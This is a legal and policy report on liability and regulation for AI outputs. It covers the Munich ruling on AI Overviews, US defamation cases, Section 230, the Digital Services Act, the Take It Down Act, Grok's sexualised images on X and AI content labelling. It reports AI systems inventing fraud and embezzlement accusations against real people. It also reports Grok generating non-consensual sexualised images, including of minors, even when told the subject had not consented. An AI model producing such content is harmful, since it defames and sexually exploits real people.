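The Munich case (26 O 869/26) concerned summaries containing accusations of this last kind. The plaintiffs were a publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary, which mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, somebody searched for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It said the firm lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid and used different names to make itself harder to identify. It also gave advice on how to respond. A second search six days later produced a claim about unexpected invoices after phone calls. Both summaries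 cited a law firm's article that mentioned neither plaintiff.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still returned similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries were different, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

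The court granted most of the injunction on 28 May. It found that Google was a direct infringer, which causes the harm by its own conduct, rather than an indirect one, which only contributes to someone else's. It reached this finding because the summary answered the question in its own words and under its own headings and, more important to the court, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the theory of liability as unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

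Google relied on the 2018 decision about search engines and a 2013 decision about autocomplete, both of which tied the operator's duties to notice. The court considered neither comparable because Google could check a summary against its source pages without contacting anyone, but couldn't investigate whether every page on the web was true. People can also navigate the internet with ordinary links, so a duty to check summaries would not threaten search itself. This reasoning is close to Calabresi's argument about the cheapest cost avoider, although the court didn't estimate the cost of checking.

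The court also reasoned that the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites over a statement those owners had never made. So if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with further research. German press law already protects people against false headlines that readers see without opening the newspaper, and an AI Overview is also complete enough to read on its own. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In support of the court, Techdirt adds that the Pew Research Center found people click on fewer links when a summary appears, and that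 an invented claim has no source to check.

The disputed summaries were labelled as AI-generated, and a menu led to further explanation, but the court found no sign in the text itself that it might be unreliable. The court didn't decide whether a prominent warning beside the accusation would have helped, but it probably wouldn't have helped much, given what the court said about disproving a statement later.

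### How far the ruling goes

The injunction bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google argued that the summaries had already changed, but it had given no binding undertaking, and the court thought the old claims could return. The publishers lost on two points. They hadn't shown that a claim about working with a debt collector was false, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The court also found that neither summary accused them of selling subscriptions in a dubious way and collecting debts. That finding is odd, because the first summary, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a "known scheme" of almost exactly that kind.

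The ruling does not establish that Google is liable for everything its AI writes. Under German law an injunction against an infringer doesn't require fault, while damages generally do, and the publishers did not ask for damages in these proceedings. The judges also left open whether Google has to check a summary only after a complaint, since the publishers had undoubtedly complained. A company that promptly corrected a false summary might therefore still avoid liability in some cases. But the court clearly rejected a duty limited to obvious violations.

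It is also an interim ruling. The publishers only had to make their case credible, and they did so partly with a sworn statement that they had no connection with the dubious companies. Google said in June that it would appeal, and it described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to So. No appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Germany's Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals in interim proceedings, so it could decide the question only after a full trial in this or another case.

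Other German decisions are mixed. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trade mark claim over AI texts that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court held in LG Berlin II (2026) that Google did not steer the content of the texts and only created the technical conditions for presenting what other websites said.

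The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the two rulings in *KI Flash* (2026) and considers them compatible. The Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source, while the Munich summaries added accusations and advice. The test in trade mark law is also different, because it depends on whether a company used the mark in its own commercial communication. These differences explain the outcomes, but the courts still describe the same product differently. The Munich court says Google alone influences the algorithms that write the answer, while the Berlin court says Google doesn't control what the answer contains. A higher court will probably have to choose between these descriptions eventually.

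Another German ruling, on copyright, suggests that Google would rarely succeed if it blamed the person who typed "scam". The ruling's headnotes, published by the legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), state that a language model's operators are liable for infringing outputs because they control those outputs. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt isn't enough. That ruling is also under appeal.

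### Two American defamation cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about warnings. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 the court gave judgment for the company without a trial.

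The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he supplied, OpenAI warned its users about errors, and he soon established that the story was false. Walters also had no adequate evidence that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230, so the court did not decide whether the statute protects a chatbot.

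This was a weak case for testing the law, because one reader saw the false answer, and that reader was sceptical and didn't publish it. The Munich publishers had a better claim. A summary on a public search page could reach any customer who wondered whether to trust them, and they asked for the statement to be stopped, which didn't require them to prove fault or loss.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is closer to the Munich case. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued in 2025 over AI Overviews that said the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. The company says customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim, and it seeks at least $110 million. The case was still pending at the end of 2025, with no ruling on Google's liability. If the company can prove the cancellations, it will have the evidence of loss that Walters lacked.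 It must still prove fault, and a court may have to decide whether Google knew about the error or should have caught it.

### Section 230 as a defence in the Ninth Circuit

Section 230 became less useful to defendants in August 2026, even in cases where it applies. Litigants in American courts can usually appeal only after the trial court has finished with a case. A right not to be sued at all is an exception, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect it. In *California v. Meta*, a trial judge refused to apply Section 230 to lawsuits over social media addiction, and Meta and TikTok wanted to appeal immediately.

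On 10 August a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel held that they couldn't, because Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. The statute does say that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. But Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, noted that this sentence was added to the bill late, among what Congress called "minor modifications", and found it unlikely that such a change created an immunity from suit. More than 3,000 lawsuits can now go ahead, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026).

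Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services, not just large companies, will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars. Cope argues that they will take down users' speech to avoid these suits. Techdirt adds that the Ninth Circuit had itself warned in *Roommates* against exposing websites to "death by ten thousand duck-bites", meaning many claims that are individually weak but expensive together.

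The objection is serious for small forums, which may run out of money before reaching an appeal they expect to win. But the ruling changes less than its critics sometimes suggest, because a trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start under Section 230. Only defendants who lose at that stage face the delay.

Companies that generate answers are quite likely to lose an early ruling on Section 230, because their protection is so uncertain. In the Ninth Circuit, they might have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 covers AI text. The documents would help a plaintiff in Wolf River's position, who can't otherwise see how the error arose. But waiting until after trial would delay the appeal rulings that everyone needs, and many cases will settle first.

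### Whether generated text deserves a safe harbour

The argument for some protection from liability starts with the fact that nobody can guarantee a correct answer. Techdirt points out that Google could remove AI Overviews from Germany and keep its search engine there, while a chatbot company has little to offer without generated answers and might leave the country. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Techdirt quotes, thinks liability could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable.

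Over-removal is a concern here as well. The law firm's article in the Munich case warned people about companies that apparently did deserve suspicion. If search companies stopped their AI from mentioning scams at all, readers would no longer see such warnings in AI answers, although they could still find the article through a link.

However, the usual reason for a safe harbour is that the injured person can pursue whoever wrote the words, and an accusation invented by the AI has no author besides the company. The company also chose to put the generated answer above the links, and it can automatically check the answer against its sources, though this would miss some errors.

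Removing content on notice works poorly for generated text. A post stays the same until someone deletes it, but Google's AI writes a new answer for each query, as LG Berlin II notes, so there is no single item to take down. The person harmed may never see the answer a customer saw. To comply with a notice, a company would have to block the false claim however the AI phrases it and whatever the query.

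Abiri (2025) takes a middle position in *Generative AI as Digital Media*. The paper treats generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media, and suggests adjusting legal shields like Section 230 so that companies have to limit harmful content without giving up free speech. This leaves open what exactly companies would have to do to keep the protection.

The best test is probably whether a source supports the claim. If a summary accurately repeats a false accusation from a linked page, the page's author can be held responsible, and the search company could have something like the hosting safe harbour, with a duty to act on notice. If no source contains the accusation, the company should be responsible for it as its own speech. A court can usually tell these cases apart by reading the sources, as the Munich judges did. Under this rule, a company would have no protection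 for chatbot answers based on training data alone, because it could not point to a source.

It is harder to say whether such a company should also pay damages for an error it could not reasonably have caught. Under a negligence rule, a company that had checked its answers properly would not have to pay, and a firm like Wolf River would bear the loss. Strict liability would compensate the firm but give AI companies more reason to avoid answering questions about named businesses.

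## What large platforms and search engines must do

Courts usually decide who is responsible for a false or harmful output after the damage has happened. Two newer laws are meant to work sooner. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest services to identify and reduce the risks in their own design every year. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours if the person shown did not agree to its publication. The DSA already applied to X when Grok began undressing women and girls in images there, but the US removal requirement took effect about four months later.

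### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The strictest part of the DSA covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which is about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each service, and the extra duties start four months later. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. The company assesses its systemic risks, meaning society-wide dangers from the design or use of its service. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The company must repeat the assessment every year, and also before it launches a function that is likely to have a critical effect on these risks.
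2. It takes reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks it found, such as changing a ranking system.
3. An independent auditor, at the company's expense, checks at least once a year whether it has complied. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain what it will do about it.
4. The company publishes the assessment, the measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, and may leave out confidential material.

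The Commission can investigate at any point and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A recent case against Meta concerns alleged failures at the first two steps. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe the danger from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram was. Some of these advertisements used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who appeared to have profited from an investment. The Commission found that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. It wants Meta to verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks, among other measures. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

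The Commission opened those proceedings in April 2024, so it took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Publication is also slow. The first platforms the Commission designated had to comply from August 2023, but their assessments and audits were not published until November 2024. The Commission gets the assessments much earlier, but outsiders may not learn how a company assessed a new feature until millions of people have used it for a year.

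### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Stanciuc puts the compliance deadline at the end of November, but the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, until January 2027. The duties had therefore not begun by early December. If OpenAI follows the same timetable as the first platforms, people outside the Commission may not read its first assessment until spring 2028.

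OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. That number leaves out a lot of what people do with ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can also answer without searching the web. The Commission's decision does not seem to distinguish between the two functions. The Commission has dealt with mixed products before, and it based Snapchat's designation on its social network, not its messaging service.

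Whether the duties cover ordinary chat is unresolved. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether a local builder is honest. If ChatGPT searches the web before answering, OpenAI must consider the risks of that answer. If it answers from its training data alone, the question falls outside search, although the user typed it into the same box and may not notice a difference.

The DSA requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could arguably count as one of these. They add that even if that argument fails, OpenAI would still have to examine how its model selects, ranks and cites sources, because those choices shape the search answers. This assessment could include the effect on news publishers, since the DSA lists media pluralism as a concern. The argument for including chat looks fairly strong, because the same model often decides whether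 a question needs a search. If the duties covered only search, a company could reduce its legal exposure by having the model search less, which would probably make the answers worse.

Shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would sell ads in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable collection of the ads it shows.

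### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, immediately made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing an image after a complaint about it.

Only the person in the image, or someone with authority to act for them, can make a valid request. Playboy's form, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, asks for a signature, enough information to find the image, a short good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. This duty covers deepfakes and copies of the image, according to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

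The FTC enforces the removal duty, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them. On 20 May 2026 Newsroom America reported that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed people to a complaint site if an image was still up after 48 hours. No FTC lawsuit against a platform under the Act seemed to be public by early December, so it is hard to tell how well platforms comply.

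The Act covers only "intimate" images, which must show nudity or certain kinds of sexual activity, and a deepfake must also look real to a reasonable person. A fake picture of a student in a bikini would often fall outside it, however humiliating she finds it. This gap is important for Grok because many users asked it for such pictures.

The main risk to lawful images is false notices. Someone who is embarrassed by a lawful picture of themselves, or regrets agreeing to it, might claim it is non-consensual. An adult performer's rival could send a notice while pretending to represent her. The platform has two days to decide, and the Act protects it from liability if it wrongly removes an image in good faith, which adds to the usual incentive to over-remove.

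American copyright law, which also uses removal on notice, lets the person who posted the material contest a complaint and allows damages against people who knowingly lie in one. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many notices are false, so the objection is based on incentives and experience with copyright. It doesn't justify a longer deadline, since two extra weeks online harm a real victim much more than a mistaken removal harms most people. A better remedy would be to keep the 48 hours and let the uploader appeal while the image stays offline.

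### Grok's images on X

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that let them alter photographs of real people, The Independent reports. Users could ask Grok to put someone in a bikini or a sexual pose. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes an image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and a child's "before-school selfie" that was altered to show her in a bikini. Other targets included singers, actors and Kamala Harris.

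The best-known estimate, of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X has previously sued. CCDH started from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in that period and took a random sample of 20,000. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. That is 65% of the sample. Applying the share to the whole gives CCDH's total:

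12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample this large, chance has little effect on the estimate. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is about 30,000 images either way. Misclassified images could change the estimate much more. If a tenth of the images that CCDH counted as sexualised were not sexualised, and it missed none that were, the true total would be about 2.7 million.

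CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children. That figure implies that about 101 images in the sample did. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. It is also often hard to tell the age of a person in an altered picture.

The New York Times (2026) made its own count and reached a lower figure, conservatively estimating that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, contained sexualised images of women. A third analysis, cited in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour during one day. The three counts use different periods and definitions, but they all come to between 160,000 and 275,000 images a day, so the scale doesn't depend on trusting CCDH.

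Reports of the estimate often overstate what CCDH found. CCDH didn't look at the original photographs or the prompts and didn't determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, but the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Some of the images may show adults who asked for them, or people who don't exist. Other reports refer to 3 million victims, but users could make many pictures of the same woman, and the number of real people affected is unknown. The images in the children's estimate aren't all necessarily illegal abuse material either, because CCDH's criteria for sexualised images were broader than those in criminal law.

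### What X changed

On 14 January, five days after limiting the image feature to subscribers, X added technical limits on using Grok to undress people in images. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. A woman's protection could then depend on where the person making the image was, or appeared to be.

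X did not remove all the existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, Engadget reports. That percentage is rough because it represents only about 29 images, but outside researchers had been able to find them. Some images also remained available through a direct link after X had removed the post. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the subject had not consented.

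A removal duty like the American one could not have contained this. At CCDH's rate of about 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have added more than half a million before the first 48-hour deadline passed. Each woman would also have had to find her own picture and report it. The useful decision was whether to release the feature in that form, and the DSA requires platforms to consider that in advance.

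### The investigations

The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 and had not reached a decision by early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item". The reports' sections on protecting minors were mostly about keeping them away from unsuitable content, with little about adults making sexual pictures of them.

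It would be a weak excuse for X to say that some of these assessments came before the image feature, because Grok had been available on X since late 2023 and the DSA requires a new assessment before a risky new function launches. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and rejects X's better argument, that Grok is a separate service. She found that the company offers Grok in three variants and concluded that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way.

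The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for other reasons, including blue checkmarks that it considered deceptive. The decision, in late 2025, ended a two-year investigation and was the first fine under the law. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul it, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules. A decision on Grok could easily be challenged in court too.

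Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, moved faster at the start. It contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. As of its 14 October update, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had produced no provisional finding on illegal content.

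During the investigation, Ofcom also discovered that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, a fault with no direct connection to Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom set that part of the investigation aside without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

Quick fixes like this also weaken Ofcom's most powerful threat, which is to ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers stop serving a site. Ofcom can seek such an order only while the breach continues, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee. A company that stops in time therefore avoids the order, even if it could easily start again. Griffiths suggests that Parliament remove this condition and consider letting Ofcom order urgent temporary measures itself. The second proposal would fit a case like Grok better, because most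 of the known harm occurred within two weeks.

In the United States, the state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, took the lead. California opened an investigation in mid-January and on 16 January demanded that xAI stop the images immediately, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they asked how the company would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their pictures. The last measure would have prevented many of the images without anyone having to judge what counts as sexual.

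Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July xAI sued to block the law on free-speech grounds. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Grok but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle wonders whether new bans are the best approach when regulators have yet to enforce the existing rules against X. But the bans address developers more directly and would apply even to a tool that never posts anything on a platform.

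### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok's images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also reports that SpaceX had warned investors in October that Virginia might sue. The defendants include X, Grok's developer and SpaceX, which now owns both. The developer was called xAI in January and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence.

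Both states rely on consumer protection law. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia argues that the companies left out safeguards that most large AI developers use, marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, and then misled the public in January about having fixed the problem. Users could still make the images in Grok's own app and on its website. Virginia also argues that limiting the feature to subscribers did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

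Some of the evidence comes from instructions for Grok that the company published. According to Virginia, the company told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. If a court accepts this reading, the company will find it harder to describe the images as an unforeseen misuse.

The company replied that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent and that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways around them. It wants those individuals prosecuted. They may well deserve it, but their guilt doesn't refute the states' claim that the company misled people about its own product.

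Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, along with the profits and an order against further violations. The total will depend heavily on how violations are counted, since ten thousand would come to $25 million and a million to $2.5 billion. The states still have to prove their allegations, and a consumer law built around misleading statements is not quite suited to a woman who never used Grok or believed the company's claims about it. Private plaintiffs, including three teenagers in Tennessee, are suing separately. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that abusers in the teenagers' case used pictures from a school yearbook and a homecoming event to make sexual material of one of the girls.

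### When developer, deployer and platform are one company

The companies behind Grok and X could see the request, the photograph, the result, the account that made the request and the complaints afterwards, information that is usually split between an app maker and a social platform. They could have trained the model differently, changed its instructions, blocked the replies or removed the posts. The excuse that a company can't see what its partners do is therefore much weaker here. A court should also find it easier to decide who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

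But common ownership also removes a check. An independent social network might have blocked a chatbot that was filling its pages with fake nudes, and an independent developer might have cut off a customer that used its model this way. X had a reason to keep Grok, because a popular image tool could bring people to both products. Virginia alleges that the companies weakened the safeguards to promote a lagging chatbot to X's users. So the pressure had to come from regulators, journalists, the countries that temporarily blocked Grok, and people who wanted app stores to remove it.

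UK law still treats X and the standalone Grok service differently. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could investigate X but not the standalone service's creation of illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, search results and pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the web, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or the user can share it with others on the service. Ofcom's powers over an identical picture from the same model could therefore depend on which of the company's products the user had opened.

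| Rules | Images that Grok posts on X | Images that a user makes in Grok's own app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Probably covered, though X's reports ignored Grok | Uncertain; depends on what counts as a related system |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covered | Mostly outside, with exceptions for pornography and sharing |
| US removal duty | Covered since May 2026 if the image is intimate enough | Probably outside until someone posts the image on a platform |
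| UK data protection law | Under investigation | Under investigation |
| Virginia and Oregon consumer law | Part of the lawsuits | Part of the lawsuits |

The rules in the first three rows depend on the type of service. Data protection and consumer law instead apply to what a company did with people's data or told its customers, so they can cover the same conduct across different products. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is therefore investigating both X and xAI, and its investigation covers the development and deployment of Grok.

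A company with several roles shouldn't be able to choose which of them it reports on. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define "related systems" clearly so that platforms can't leave out a built-in service at will. Deciding how far the definition should reach is difficult because a large group may own dozens of products that have little to do with its platform. A workable test might be whether people can use the tool from inside the platform or post its output there in a step or two. Grok's replies on X would pass, and its separate app probably would if it has a button for sharing to X. Ordinary chat in ChatGPT would also pass, because users reach it through the same box as search.

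Combining the companies may also raise the maximum fine for Grok. The DSA caps fines at 6% of the provider's turnover, and SpaceX earns much more from rockets and satellites than X does from advertising. If the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, the cap will be several times higher than if it counts only X's, and SpaceX would have good reason to contest that choice in court.

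## Labels on AI-made content, from generator to platform

Labelling rules are more modest than removal duties. They are meant to tell people that AI made a picture, recording or text, whether or not it harms anyone. A label would have done little for the women in Grok's bikini pictures, because Grok posted many of them under its own name, which already showed that AI had made them. Labels are more useful against content that passes for real, such as the fake celebrity endorsements in scam advertisements on Facebook.

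A label depends on several companies each doing their part. The generator adds a hidden mark to the file, editing programs keep the mark, the platform reads it, and the viewer sees a notice. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of AI-made files would reach viewers with a notice (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

### How a generator marks a file

A generator can attach provenance data to the file or hide a watermark in the content itself. The leading open format for provenance data comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the public name for the resulting records is Content Credentials. A C2PA record works roughly like this:

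1. The generator writes statements about the file, for example that an AI model created it on a certain date.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate shows which company the key belongs to.
4. An editing program that supports the format adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one.
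5. A platform's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and decides whether it trusts the certificates.

Altering one of these credentials breaks its signature, but anyone can delete the whole credential. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, is therefore only partly right to call them tamperproof. A valid signature also proves only who made the statements in a credential, not that they are true.

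An invisible watermark is harder to separate from a picture than a signed record is. The generator makes tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Google's version is SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on it. A watermark usually holds much less information than a signed record, but it can be used to look up a lost record in a database, which is a good reason to use both.

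Ordinary text has nowhere to store provenance data, so a generator has to put the watermark in its choice of words. This works poorly for short passages, which contain few choices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text, and experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

### How a mark gets lost or misleads

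The simplest way to lose provenance data is to take a screenshot, which creates a new file without the old record. Social networks also often strip this data from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy, according to Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. The privacy concern is reasonable, since a photograph's data can reveal where someone lives, but a platform could delete the location and keep the AI record.

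A watermark often survives a screenshot, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to turn off watermarking. Users can also try to damage a watermark by distorting or regenerating the image.

A platform cannot use even an intact watermark without the right detector. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each AI company's own checking tool. It adds that no technique yet meets the EU's legal requirement that marks be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

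Platforms can also put AI labels on real photographs. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on pictures they had only retouched. The provenance data correctly recorded the use of an AI editing tool, but the label suggested that the whole picture was fake. Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

Platforms that look for unmarked AI content face a harder problem, because even a good detector mislabels many pictures when most uploads are real. If 5% of a million uploaded pictures were AI-made, a detector that caught 90% of those but also flagged 1% of the real ones would label 45,000 pictures correctly and 9,500 wrongly. About one label in six would be wrong. If only 1% of the pictures were AI-made, more than half of the labels would be wrong.

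### Who has to do what under three laws

Governments are increasingly interested in such marks. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, studied 409 laws and policies from around the world on false or harmful online information. They found that since 2023 new rules have increasingly focused on platforms' systems, victims' remedies and provenance, and less on whether individual claims are true. The EU, California and China now all regulate labels, but they make different companies responsible for them.

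| Company or person | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | Hidden mark and a way to detect it | Hidden mark and a free detection tool, for large generators | Hidden label, plus a visible one where content could mislead |
| Person who posts | Businesses must label deepfakes; private users are exempt | No duty | Must declare AI content |
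| Platform | Encouraged to keep marks | Must read provenance data and show it, from 2027 | Must check for hidden labels and show a notice |
| Model-hosting site | No duty for hosting alone | May not knowingly offer systems that add no mark, from 2027 | No separate duty |
| App store | No duty | No duty | Must ask about AI functions and check labelling |
| Camera maker | No duty | Must build in provenance data, from 2028 | No duty |

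**The European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes an amendment that became law just days earlier. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

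The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply. It generally requires both signed provenance data and an invisible watermark for pictures, audio and video, because no single technique is good enough. According to IPTC, only C2PA currently fits the code's description of the signed data. Text of more than 200 tokens (word fragments, perhaps 150 words in total) needs only a watermark. Companies that sign the code also promise to keep existing marks when a user feeds a marked file into their systems, and to offer free detection. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker no longer has to try each one.

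The platform is the weak point in the EU's scheme. The non-binding guidelines say that a platform that only carries other people's AI content is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. The European Commission "strongly encourages" such companies to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require it. The Digital Services Act may still require very large platforms to label deepfakes as part of reducing their systemic risks.

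Private individuals are exempt too, even if they post a deepfake on social media. If someone uses a foreign app to make a fake video of a neighbour and posts it on a small social network, only the app maker has a duty under Article 50, and regulators may be unable to enforce it abroad. The neighbour can still rely on other laws, because the exemption doesn't make the video lawful.

Another dispute is whether the duty should start with the company that trains the model. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that the burden falls too heavily on small app makers, even though model developers are fewer, richer and better able to build in a strong watermark. They suggest treating a company that sells ready-to-use access to its model as the provider of a full AI system. The Commission's guidelines only encourage developers of stand-alone models to add marks. That seems like a missed opportunity for models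 that stay on the developer's computers, where app makers can't switch the watermark off. It matters less for open models, whose users can remove the mark, although a default mark would still label content from people who never think to do so.

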